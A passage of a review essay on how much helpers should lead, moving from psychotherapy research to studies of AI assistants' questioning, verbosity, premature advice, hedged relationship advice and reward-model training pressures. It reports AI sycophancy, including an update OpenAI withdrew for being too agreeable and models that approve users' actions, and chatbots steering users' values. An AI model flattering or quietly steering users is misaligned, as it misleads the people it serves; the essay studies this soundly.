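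This evidence supports Rogers more than it supports his imitators. He required that the client perceive the therapist's understanding, and clients' ratings come closest to measuring that. But there is no good evidence that simply reflecting more often helps anyone.

### Steering toward change, and pushing

Motivational interviewing is a further test because its counselors both follow and steer. Its theorists propose two ways it could work, which match the two halves of the MITI's global ratings. In the technical explanation, the counselor draws out change talk, and hearing themselves argue for change moves clients to act. In the relational explanation, the counselor's empathy and partnership help clients change. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill et al., 2018) found modest support for the technical explanation and none for the relational one. Counselors who used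 more of the recommended skills heard more change talk, but also more sustain talk, in which clients argue against changing. Clients whose talk leaned further toward change were more likely to cut down on drinking, drugs or other risky behavior. More sustain talk went with worse results, but the amount of change talk alone predicted little.

This evidence counts against the view that only the relationship matters, but it is correlational too. A woman who has half decided to drink less will talk more about drinking less and then drink less, whatever the counselor emphasizes. To show that the steering made the difference, researchers would need to have counselors reflect one side for some clients and both sides for others.

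Researchers have tested pushing, as opposed to leaning, in experiments. In *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, Gerald Patterson and Marion Forgatch (1985) studied therapists who were training parents to manage difficult children. Parents tended to become less cooperative just after the therapist taught or confronted them, and more cooperative after support. The researchers then had therapists deliberately raise and lower their amount of teaching and confronting within the same sessions, and the parents' resistance rose and fell with it. The experiment included few families, but deliberately changing a behavior is a far better test of its effect than counting how often it occurs. Parent training consists largely of teaching, and Patterson and Forgatch concluded that therapists need to do the thing that provokes resistance and need skill in handling it afterward.

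Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Problem Drinking*, randomly assigned drinkers to hear the results of a check-up from a confrontational counselor or a client-centered one. The confrontational style produced more resistance, but the two groups did not differ overall in how much they drank. Across clients, the more a counselor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later, with a high correlation of 0.65. This correlation does not prove that confrontation backfires, although people often cite it as proof. Only the counselor's style was randomized, and the clients who provoked the most confrontation may have been the least ready to stop drinking. With only 42 people, including a waiting group, the study could also have missed a real difference between the styles.

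Besser and Zeigler-Hill (2026), in *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters*, ran a much larger experiment that was much less like real therapy. They had 972 Israeli adults read about the same clinical situation, followed by either a validating reply that supported the client's autonomy or a more directive and challenging one. Readers of the validating reply felt more understood, less resistant and more willing to continue. Because the replies were randomly assigned, their wording clearly caused the difference. However, the replies differed in warmth as well as in direction, and a therapist could tell a client what to do and still sound validating, so the experiment can't show that direction was the problem. Participants also only reported how willing they were to continue, since they had no actual therapy to return to.

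So there is decent causal evidence that pushing people provokes resistance in the moment. The evidence that this resistance leads to worse results months later is mostly correlational. Milder direction may even help. *Attributed Contribution of Therapist's Emotional Variables to Psychotherapeutic Effectiveness* (Romero-Moreno, Paramio and colleagues, 2021) reports from earlier research that moderate directiveness is mostly associated with better outcomes, and that good therapists vary it with the phase of treatment, the problem and the client's personality. This fits Vansteenkiste and colleagues' distinction between coercion and structure, though a correlation can't confirm it.

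### Clients who resist and clients who want to be led

An average near zero can hide two groups of clients who need opposite approaches. The best-known proposal is that the groups differ in reactance, a person's tendency to resist when they feel their freedom is threatened. Everyone shows some reactance, but some people will abandon a plan they had already made because somebody else recommended it.

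The psychologist Larry Beutler and his colleagues have argued for decades that therapists should adjust to a client's reactance, or resistance to being directed. In a 1991 trial, they randomly assigned 63 depressed patients to cognitive therapy, an emotionally expressive therapy or a supportive, largely self-directed one. The more defensive patients improved most in the self-directed treatment, while the less defensive did better in cognitive therapy than in the self-directed treatment. Beutler's team later combined studies covering 1,208 patients and reached the same conclusion, that highly reactant clients do better with less directive therapists and less reactant clients with more directive ones. Besser and Zeigler-Hill treat this review as one of the clearest demonstrations that the same therapist style suits some clients and not others.

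If it holds up, this is the most useful finding in the literature for deciding when to lead. The 1991 study assigned clients to therapies at random, so a difference in how reactant clients did in the two therapies is an effect of the therapy. It is less certain that reactance is the reason, because reactance can't be randomly assigned. Reactant people may also be angrier, younger or less trusting of professionals, and any of these might make directive therapy fail. The therapies also differed in more than directiveness. Clients in the nondirective therapy worked mostly alone with reading material, which isn't the same as spending an hour with a therapist like Rogers.

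A newer study gives some reason for caution. In *Intake Characteristics as Predictors of Psychotherapy Outcome in a Practice Research Network*, Fernández-Álvarez, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2024) followed 259 patients at a clinic in Buenos Aires. Therapists rated each patient's reactance from 1 to 5 after the first interview. Once the researchers accounted for patients' distress, social support and circumstances, reactance did not reliably predict who improved. They regard this as contradicting earlier work, but it doesn't contradict Beutler. All the therapists had the same training in a mainly cognitive behavioral approach, and the study didn't measure how directive each one was, so a good therapist could have been less directive with reactant patients and erased the difference in outcomes. The study does show how rough the measurement can be, since a therapist has to judge from one conversation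 how much a stranger dislikes being told what to do.

Besser and Zeigler-Hill looked for a similar pattern and didn't find it. They expected people high in narcissistic rivalry, who are defensive about status, to react especially badly to the directive reply. Those people reported more resistance to both replies, but the difference between the two replies was no larger for them than for anyone else.

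A therapist can also ask clients what they prefer, for example with the Cooper-Norcross Inventory of Preferences, a questionnaire that covers how far they want the therapist to take the lead and how much emotion, warmth and challenge they would like. Besser and Zeigler-Hill cite meta-analyses in which clients whose therapy matched their preferences were more satisfied, more likely to finish and modestly better off at the end. The higher completion rate may matter most, because therapy can't help clients who have left, and it gives some support to Cain's suspicion that nondirectiveness leads some clients to quit. However, in studies that only compare matched with unmatched clients, the matched clients may differ in other ways, such as being able to afford a choice of therapist.

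Most people in the survey that Cooper cites wanted the therapist to lead, but some of them might not do better that way. A reactant client may ask for firm guidance and then resist it. As Ong and colleagues would point out, a client who has learned to defer to others may ask for guidance out of that habit, when the habit is the problem. A client's preference could therefore favor a directive therapist while their reactance favors a nondirective one. The Sheffield trial didn't test how people with firm preferences would do, because it admitted only patients with no strong preference between the two therapies.

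### If a therapist never leads

Suppose a therapist decided never to lead, whoever the client was. Whether that beat always leading would depend on the mix of clients:

- Average gain from never leading = *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*

Here *p* is the share of clients who do better when followed, *b* is how much better they do, and *a* is how much worse the rest do. If a quarter of clients did 2 points better on a depression questionnaire when followed and the rest did 2 points worse, the policy would leave clients 1 point worse off on average. If the shares were reversed, it would leave them 1 point better off. These numbers are invented. The near-zero averages in most of the trials can't show whether the real gains and losses are large or tiny.

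If the two groups exist, a therapist who could tell them apart would do better than one who always led or never led. In the first example, leading the three quarters who benefit from it and following the rest would beat never leading by 1.5 points and always leading by 0.5. The advantage shrinks with every client the therapist misjudges, and a therapist who misjudged half of each group would do no better than by tossing a coin for each client.

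The experiments on resistance suggest a less risky approach: follow at first, watch how the client responds to a small suggestion, and lead further only if the client takes it up. A wrong guess would then only briefly irritate the client. No trial described here compared this sequence with a fixed style, so it is only a reasonable guess. Grant would object that the therapist is now assessing the client, and Cain would say that asking her is simpler.

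A therapist who holds the principled view can accept all of this evidence and still refuse to lead. The evidence is a bigger problem for the instrumental view, because it leans toward giving direction to severely depressed people who want structured treatment and don't mind instructions.

The trials mostly measured symptoms, which limits how well they can support either view. Depression questionnaires don't measure whether a client's decisions were her own. A woman whose therapist talked her into leaving her husband could have the same score a year later as a woman who reached that decision herself. Rogers would have cared about the difference, and the two women might too. The average change in a depression score is only indirect evidence of how much a helper should lead someone who has a decision to make but no disorder to treat.

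## How much do current AI assistants lead?

When researchers told language models from 2023 to act as therapists, the models offered solutions far more often than human therapists did. In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used a method they named BOLT to compare replies from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 with high- and low-quality sessions of motivational interviewing. The share of replies that offered a solution was 9 to 32 percentage points higher for the models than for the average therapist, and all four models offered solutions more often than therapists did even in the low-quality sessions. Most of the models also asked fewer questions than therapists, although all four reflected more often on clients' needs and strengths. When Chiu and colleagues told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to offer fewer solutions, GPT-4's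 rate fell from 48 to 27 percent, but GPT-3.5's hardly changed. Studies of newer models only partly confirm the finding about advice, and one of them contradicts the finding about questions.

### Questions where a therapist would reflect

Baldo and colleagues made a similar comparison in August 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra. They used transcripts of CBT and closely related therapies, some from real treatment and some from training demonstrations. For each therapist turn, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write its own reply. In a second experiment, the models ran whole sessions with 40 clients simulated by another model. A separate model sorted the replies into the ten categories that the five psychologists had tried out, and its labels matched the psychologists' about as closely as theirs matched one another's.

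The table gives the share of replies in six of the categories, averaged over the three models. One reply can count in several rows. The tools column comes from an extra step that Baldo and colleagues added to the first experiment.

| Kind of reply | Therapists | Models continuing the therapists' sessions | The same, with tools | Models running the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 27% | 64% | 44% | 46% |
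| Reflecting or validating | 57% | 18% | 36% | 45% |
| Interpretation | 3% | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| Planning an action | 4% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| Teaching or practicing a skill | 8% | 8% | 8% | under 1% |
| Explaining a problem or treatment | 5% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The models asked questions more than twice as often as the therapist whose session they were continuing, and reflected what the client said about a third as often. In one transcript, a client says that their marriage has ended and that they feel very low and anxious. The therapist suggests starting with the depression and asks whether that sounds all right. Of the 16 replies that the models wrote at this point, 14 only asked a question, such as how long ago the divorce happened. The therapist's reply is directive because it picks the topic for the session, but a question about dates picks a narrower topic and gives the client no sign that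 they have been understood.

Models behaved differently when they ran the session themselves than when they supplied replies in therapists' sessions. They reflected about as often as they asked questions, and interpreted about four times as often as the therapists in the transcripts. They also stopped teaching skills. In the therapists' sessions they had continued exercises the therapist had begun, but they almost never started one. A developer who tested an assistant only by inserting its replies into human sessions would therefore get a poor idea of how it behaves alone with a user, which is how people use it.

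The models' excess questioning may come partly from their instructions. Baldo and colleagues limited each reply to two sentences, told the models to ask, reflect, or propose a focus but never to combine these, and said that a single question was a valid reply. The therapists had no such rules. The coding also favors the therapists because it counts a lone "okay" as showing understanding. Therapists often say "okay" in speech, but a chatbot would rarely type it as a whole reply.

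The simulated clients also had instructions to send at least 40 messages and to respond to any suggestion with several messages of questions and doubts, which gives a model reasons to keep planning. In one session, GLM 5.2 proposed a ten-minute sketch, asked when the client could fit it in, asked for one small thing the client could do for their body, settled on a day for the client to call a doctor, and summarized the plan. A real client might have changed the subject after the model proposed the sketch.

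The rules for replies can't explain all of the questioning, because the models asked fewer questions under the same limits once Baldo and colleagues gave them tools. Tools are normally functions, such as a calculator or web search, that a model can call while composing an answer. Here each kind of reply was a tool, and the model had to call at least one before writing. Questions fell from 64 to 44 percent, and reflections doubled. The average gap between the models' rates and the therapists', across the categories, shrank from 7.8 percentage points to 4.2. Putting the same descriptions of each kind of reply into the instructions only reduced the gap to 7.3. The effect of the tools varied a good deal between models, with GPT 5.6 Terra's gap falling from 9.3 points to 2.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 9.5 to 7.5.

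That is useful to anyone who wants to change a model's manner without retraining it. But a model that resembles these therapists doesn't necessarily lead less, because CBT therapists set agendas, explain how anxiety works and rehearse skills with their clients. Baldo and colleagues want future work to make models do more of what they still avoid, whereas Brodley would have considered the lack of lessons a strength. Baldo and colleagues all work at Sword Health, a health-technology company, and they proposed the tools themselves, so an independent replication would help.

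### Long replies and early solutions

Baldo and colleagues limited the models to two sentences, so they could not find out how much the models would write without a limit. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) set no limit in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*. They had GPT-4.1 play seven people who had no family or friends to support them and had learned that day that a close relative had dementia. Most of the seven differed in personality, including how easily they coped and how much they disliked being told what to do. Each talked to four models for up to ten turns a side, and GPT-5.4 then rated the 28 conversations.

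| Model | Average words per reply | Words written for each word received | Premature problem-solving, times per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 313 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 354 | 1.88 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Medium | 587 | 3.26 | 4.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 276 | 1.79 | 0.71 |

The word counts are the most reliable part of the study because they don't depend on anyone's judgment. All four models wrote more than they received, and 89 percent of their replies ran past 160 words. In the 34 recorded addiction-counseling sessions that Jha and colleagues studied, patients typically said 1.8 words for each word from the psychiatrist. The comparison is imperfect because reading differs from listening, and people can skim a long reply. But the averages also imply that the simulated help-seekers wrote roughly 150 words or more per message. Someone in shock who typed one sentence and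 got 300 words back would be in a far more lopsided conversation than any in the table.

A long reply can lead even if each sentence in it is harmless. Suppose a man writes that his mother has dementia and he doesn't know what to do, and the reply covers his feelings, her medication, legal papers, respite care and his sleep. His next message will probably be about one of those five topics, even though he may have wanted to talk about a quarrel he had with her last week.

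The evidence about early advice is weaker. The rater, GPT-5.4, counted a reply as premature problem-solving if it jumped to solutions, advice or plans before the help-seeker's situation had come out. Fonseca and colleagues describe this as a failure that all four models shared, but by their counts Mistral Medium did it often and the other three only occasionally. The rater recorded no case of a model rushing past an emotion the help-seeker had expressed, and it gave three of the models scores close to the minimum for frustrating the help-seeker's sense of autonomy. But nobody checked the ratings against a human's, and the help-seekers were simulated, so they had no autonomy to frustrate.

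The models also varied in their ratio of reflections to questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.27 reflections per question, and GPT-4.1 averaged 1.79. These ratios are rough because GPT-5.4 assigned at most one code to each long reply. Still, a user who switched between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 might notice the difference.

Counselors who tried chatbots on their own problems had similar complaints. For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues spent 18 months, up to October 2024, observing seven peer counselors who held 110 self-counseling sessions with chatbots and met regularly to discuss them. Three licensed psychologists separately reviewed 27 simulated sessions. From this work, the team identified 15 ethical violations, from abandoning users in a crisis to pretending to empathize. Several concern steering. The chatbots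 wrote at such length that one psychologist compared a session to a lecture. They also proposed solutions without asking for context, and one counselor said that the model kept offering advice nobody needed.

They also steered toward particular values. One client wrote that she came from the Global South, had broken some rules, and felt sad because her mother had found out and was hurt. The chatbot told her that her worth did not depend on what anyone else said or did, which addressed her self-esteem rather than her mother's pain. Rahman and colleagues measured a shift in the same direction, toward personal values, although one reply can't show that the two have a common cause.

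Iftikhar and colleagues listed kinds of failure but did not count how often each occurred, and developers have since replaced the models they studied, which ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3. The counselors and psychologists were trained in CBT, which affected what they saw as a failure. In one session, the client says she feels that her father wishes she had never been born. The chatbot answers that she has shared a significant pain, the feeling that her father might wish this. All three psychologists thought the reply reinforced a belief that a therapist should challenge. A client-centered therapist might have given a similar reply and called it a reflection, because it accepts her feeling and takes no position on what her father wishes.

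### Models with instructions to follow

The models in most of these studies had only brief instructions, or none that asked them to hold back. Jha and colleagues wrote a long prompt about MI and refined it by trial until the replies improved. Ten models given this prompt wrote replies for 96 composed transcripts, and no reply contained anything that the MITI counts as contrary to MI, such as unrequested persuasion. So a model that gives too much advice by default can stop when its instructions are detailed enough.

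The three best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Gemma 3, then wrote alternative replies for the 34 recorded sessions. At least 96 percent of their reflections were complex, compared with 39 percent of the psychiatrist's. The models made at least 2.8 reflections per question, compared with 1.2 for the psychiatrist. Their typical replies were also longer, at 27 to 46 words compared with the psychiatrist's 7. Gemini came first in 26 of the 34 sessions, despite the penalty for wordiness.

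Much of that lead comes from what the MITI rewards. In one session, a patient describes a father who drank straight liquor in the morning, and the psychiatrist asks whether the patient didn't want to do the same. The patient says no, they neither smoked nor drank until graduation and were more interested in sports. The psychiatrist says "Okay." One of the models instead calls this a "very conscious choice" to go in a completely different direction from the father, though the patient had not said how conscious it was. Under the MITI, the model gets credit for a complex reflection and the psychiatrist gets none, but a strict person-centered coder would object to the model's reply and accept the psychiatrist's.

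Jha and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that a simple "yeah" can be more natural and helpful than a complex reflection. The problem may also explain part of a contradiction between the studies. The scheme Baldo and colleagues used counts small acknowledgments as showing understanding, while the MITI gives no credit for them. Therapists make many such acknowledgments, so they look more reflective than the models in Baldo and colleagues' study and less reflective in the other.

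Another weakness is that the patients' lines were fixed. A model could add a motive to every reply, and the patient would never take it up or reject it. The psychiatrist's real questions also kept the session on course, because each model was given those instead of its own earlier replies. Models have done worse in live conversation. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Oster and colleagues gave GPT-4o a simpler prompt and had it talk for 45 minutes with actors playing patients. It scored 2.5 on the technical scale and 2.7 on the relational scale, both below "fair".

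### Firm advice withheld

On relationship questions, however, assistants are much less pushy than people. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) gave four models the text of 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum, without any instructions. It then compared their responses to each post with the highest-voted comment of reasonable length.

The main measure counts expressions that suggest leaving, such as "leave", "break up" and "run", and expressions that suggest staying, such as "stay", "communicate" and "forgive". The score is the share that suggest leaving. The top comments scored 0.58, and the models scored between 0.20 and 0.40. The models tended to use "might" and "could" where commenters used "should" and "need to". They also used two to five times as much therapy vocabulary as the commenters, even when answering a question about splitting the rent.

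One woman writes that her husband monitors her phone, criticizes her friendships and has started timing her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter calls this controlling, tells her she doesn't need his permission to live her life, and advises her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano calls her frustration understandable and suggests an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counseling. The models in the paper use terms like "red flag" about as readily as people do, so they seem to recognize the harm, but they don't tell the person that she may act on it.

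The gap was widest on 153 posts where at least 70 percent of the comments used the language of leaving. There the top comments scored 0.87 and the models 0.34 to 0.57. A model that held back only because it was unsure should come closer to people as cases get clearer, so van Nuenen infers that something in the models' training limits how firmly they speak. But the posts were selected because commenters talked about leaving, which raises the human score by construction and weakens this evidence. The models' scores were also 40 to 70 percent above their usual level, and the commenters' were 50 percent above theirs, so the models were proportionally about as far behind as usual.

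Another comparison in the paper is stronger evidence. On the 891 posts where all four models had independently classified the problem as some kind of harm, their advice averaged 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top comments. Their advice averaged 0.28 on posts where none of them saw harm, so recognizing harm made the models only somewhat firmer.

These results don't show that the forum's advice is right. Its voters reward bluntness, and its commenters hear one side of the story and never learn what happened next. The word list can also mislead, since "communicate" counts toward staying even if the advice is to communicate a decision to leave. The models were also small and cheap, and larger ones might answer differently. But the models could be firm. When van Nuenen asked them to answer 500 of the posts as the forum's commenters would, the gap between the models and the commenters in language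 about leaving shrank by 38 percent. Even without that request, the DeepSeek model told one woman to "RUN" from a boyfriend who expected her to cook, clean and travel 70 miles to see him.

### Which of these counts as leading?

A model can ask too many questions, advise too early and still withhold a judgment, all in one reply, because each of these affects the conversation differently. Suppose the woman whose husband times her shopping gets this answer: "How long has he been doing this? Have you told him how it makes you feel? A couples counselor could help you both communicate. Only you can decide what's right for you." The first question directs her to the history of the problem. The second implies that he may not know how she feels. The advice about counseling implies that she wants to repair the marriage. The last sentence leaves the decision to her, but only after the reply has suggested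 a way to stay without mentioning leaving.

Training may well produce this mixture. Chiu and colleagues suspect that preference training taught models to solve problems, because raters reward help with a task. Van Nuenen suspects that safety training taught them to hedge. Neither study tested its explanation.

How much of the reply counts as leading depends on the definition.

| What the model does | Content direction | Process direction | MITI |
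|---|---|---|---|
| Asks one question after another | Yes, if it picks the topics | Yes, the person is kept busy answering | Neutral, but lowers the reflection-to-question ratio |
| Advises before exploring | Yes | Only if the advice is about how to work on the problem | Counts against a counselor, unless the person asked or agreed |
| Writes far more than the person | Partly, since most topics then come from the model | Yes, it sets the pace | No code of its own, though Partnership may suffer |
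| Adds a motive to a reflection | Yes | No | Counts in a counselor's favor |
| Won't say whether to leave | Not by itself | No | No code |

Brodley and Grant would first want to know what the person had asked for. People who post on an advice forum want advice, so by Brodley's standard a model that hedges follows the woman's lead no better than a commenter who tells her to plan her exit. Brodley might also accept some of the early advice to the simulated carers, if they had asked what to do.

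None of these studies measured the effect on people's decisions. The researchers coded what models wrote, and in most cases there was no real person to influence. The hedging could still influence people in one direction. Advice to consider the partner's perspective appeared about ten times as often in GPT-4.1-nano's responses as in the commenters', and about 32 times as often in Ministral 8B's. If phrases like that make people even slightly more likely to stay, an assistant that never tells anyone what to do could keep many couples together, including some who would be better apart.

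## What does helpfulness training reward, on paper and in practice?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents about how their assistants should treat people, and neither company wants its assistant to make users' decisions for them. But a developer has to turn such a document into example replies, preference judgments and scores, and raters may reward behavior that its writers did not intend.

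### The written aims

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It defines helpfulness as more than doing what a person asks, and wants Claude to attend to:

- what the person wants right now
- the deeper goals behind the request
- standards the person hasn't stated but would expect a reply to meet
- the person's right to make decisions about their own life
- the person's wellbeing, including how they fare in the long term

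Anthropic also warns against flattery and against encouraging reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code usually doesn't want a programming lesson, but finished code may poorly serve someone who has said they want to learn.

A person-centered therapist would agree with much of this. But an assistant can serve unstated goals only by guessing what they are, and Grant objected to that sort of assessment. The definition also doesn't settle what to tell the woman who keeps thinking she should quit her job. A reflection respects her right to decide, while a suggestion might serve her deeper goal of keeping an income, and Claude has to judge which matters more.

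In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should help them think by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. The company said it would soon introduce new behavior for such decisions. It also admitted that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, and said it had withdrawn the update and changed how it used feedback.

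That October, OpenAI (2025) included a similar question in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In the example, a user who is no longer sure they like a man asks whether to break up with him. In the approved reply, the assistant says that only the user can decide and suggests thinking back to when things started to change. In the rejected one, it says yes and tells the user to move on. The assistant still steers a little in the approved reply, because it assumes that something changed and prompts the user to look for it. Rogers declined to answer Gloria in much the same way. Brodley would probably have called the approved reply paternalistic. OpenAI put the example in a section that users can't override, so on paper even a user who insists on a verdict shouldn't get one.

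Other passages in the 2025 text resemble Rogers. In conversations about mental health, OpenAI wants the assistant to help users feel heard and explore their experience instead of "fixing" the problem. But it also wants the assistant to praise users for things like reaching out, and some psychotherapy researchers have classified approval as leading the client. Another rule forbids steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including through selective emphasis. Like Grant's and Brodley's definitions, this rule concerns aims, so a chatbot could follow it and still shift people's values, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

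OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it reorganized the guidance around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". OpenAI added defaults on supporting human agency. Defaults are starting points that users and developers can override (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

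The 2025 text advised asking clarifying questions "as appropriate" when a wrong guess about the user's intent could matter. The 2026 version adds guidance on inferring people's intentions from earlier conversations, stored memories and other context. That could spare users some questions, but it could also lead an assistant to decide what a person really wants without asking. OpenAI's defaults also include avoiding sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The company retired much of its detailed style guidance in 2026, although the length and format of a reply can influence a user as much as the advice in it.

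The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's models ever began behaving as the company promised in August 2025. OpenAI calls its Model Spec partly a target, and acknowledges that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering 225 points in the spec, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for personal decisions, and two or three prompts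 per point are too few to establish how often a model tells people to leave their partners.

The hedging that van Nuenen found on relationship questions doesn't settle the matter either, because OpenAI had released GPT-4.1-nano months before making the promise. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provided some early evidence that sycophancy continued. Cheng and colleagues built one sycophantic chatbot and one that wasn't, then gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversation histories. Both models approved of what users had done about as often as the sycophantic chatbot, but OpenAI has released many models since then.

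### From a preference to a reward

According to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, developers now often generate training data from documents like these, but human feedback still plays a central role. Reward models usually learn from that feedback through a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. For two replies with scores r(A) and r(B), it reads:

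- P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 percent chance.

Suppose raters compare two replies to the woman who keeps thinking she should quit. One is a suggestion to look for another job before resigning, and the other is a reflection. Suppose also that the raters prefer the advice 70 percent of the time. That figure is invented to show the arithmetic. Solving the formula for the gap gives:

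- r(advice) − r(reflection) = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Training produces this gap by adjusting the reward model's scores until its predictions fit the records. If *P* is the predicted probability that the advice wins, then training on 100 comparisons minimizes −70 × ln(*P*) − 30 × ln(1 − *P*), which is smallest when *P* is 0.7. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 5.85 and 5 would fit as well as 0.85 and 0.

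One might expect the assistant to end up giving advice 70 percent of the time, but it is training to get high scores, and advice always scores higher. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model holds it back. If advice and reflection were the only possible replies, training would aim for this mix:

- new odds of advice = old odds of advice × e^(gap ÷ β)

The odds are the probability of advice divided by the probability of reflection, and β is the strength of the penalty.

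| Penalty (β) | Share of advice if the model started at 50% | If it started at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 77% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

With a weak penalty, the preferences of the other 30 percent of raters have almost no effect on the assistant's behavior, even if the assistant mostly reflected at the start. In real training, many other replies compete and developers stop before reaching the optimum, so the table shows the direction of the pressure but can't be used to predict the result. DPO has the same mix of replies as its optimum.

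The 70 percent could also be an average over different situations. Suppose 60 percent of messages are about practical problems, where raters choose advice 90 percent of the time, and the rest are about feelings, where they choose it 40 percent of the time. The overall figure is still 70 percent. A reward model that distinguishes the two kinds of message will score advice 2.2 points above reflection for practical problems and 0.41 points below it for feelings. Preference training could then teach an assistant to reflect instead of advising when a message is about feelings.

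A reward model can't score advice differently for different users if the difference between them doesn't show in what they type. A reactant user, who resists being told what to do, and an easygoing one might send the same sentence about quitting. The reward model would have to give the advice the same score for both, and that score would reflect the more common preference.

### Scoring one reply at a time

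The record of a comparison doesn't include what the user would have said after either reply.

Suppose the woman rates the advice about her job 7 out of 10. The conversation moves on to job sites, and she rates the next two replies 5 each. If she gets the reflection instead, she rates it 5, but then mentions that her manager has started shouting at her. The next two replies deal with the shouting, and she rates them 7 and 8. The conversation that began with the reflection totals 20 points, and the one that began with the advice totals 17. A rater who compared only the opening replies would have picked the advice, and the reward model would have learned from that choice. These ratings are also invented, but such delays are common in therapy. Jan didn't tell Rogers what his remark about the naughty little girl had started until the next morning.

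Scoring single replies favors qualities that a reader can see at once, such as completeness and warmth. Five tips look like more help than one short question, regardless of what the question would have brought out. Raters can try to imagine what will follow a reply, but they often aren't the ones with the problem. Leaving out later effects doesn't always favor advice, since it also leaves out the benefit of a sleep tip that works a week later.

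OpenAI seems to have had a similar concern when it wrote in 2025 that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment." Rating whole conversations would capture some later effects, but it would make it hard to know which of twenty replies led to the rating. Researchers have begun experimenting with rewards that cover several turns.

### What raters notice

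Raters can't deliberately mark down steering that they don't notice. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call endorsement, a kind of influence that is easy to mistake for kindness. An assistant endorses when it agrees with a user's account of events or moral judgment, which is different from accepting the user's feelings. For example, if a man believes that his friends ignored him on purpose, an assistant that replies "They clearly don't respect you" endorses his belief without ever having met the friends, whereas "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate" acknowledges his view without agreeing with it.

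The researchers took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums for venting and for asking advice. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times: once without a persona, once as a close friend of the poster and once as the poster's therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then rated 8,930 of the replies for nine behaviors, which fell into three groups:

- Soothing: accepting the person's feelings, calming them and affirming their worth.
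- Reframing: offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology or gently questioning the person's moral judgment.
- Endorsing: agreeing with the person's account of causes and motives, agreeing with their moral judgment, or raising the emotional temperature.

Each soothing behavior appeared in at least 80 percent of replies, each reframing behavior in at least 68 percent, and each endorsing behavior in 19 to 40 percent. The table shows each persona's effect compared with no persona, in standard deviations.

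| Behavior | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both personas made the model more soothing, but the friend persona increased endorsement while the therapist persona reduced it. The friend mostly endorsed posters by agreeing with their interpretations and moral judgments, in a tone no more heated than the therapist's. Replies to venting also contained more endorsement than replies to requests for advice, even after the researchers controlled for the length, topic and negativity of the posts.

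To test what ordinary readers notice, Chi and colleagues had 94 American adults each read one post and its three replies, without knowing that a model had written the replies. The readers checked each reply for the nine behaviors and rated how helpful and desirable it was. Chi and colleagues then compared the majority's answers with those of two annotators from a university counseling program, counting only the cases where both annotators agreed.

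| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters noticed the behavior when it was there | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Lay raters correctly said it was absent | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both annotators had seen, or 60 percent, even though the questionnaire asked them to look for endorsement. A rater who simply picks the better reply isn't asked to do that. The lay raters found the personas almost equally helpful, at 2.73 out of 4 for no persona, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Their ratings of desirability didn't clearly differ between personas either.

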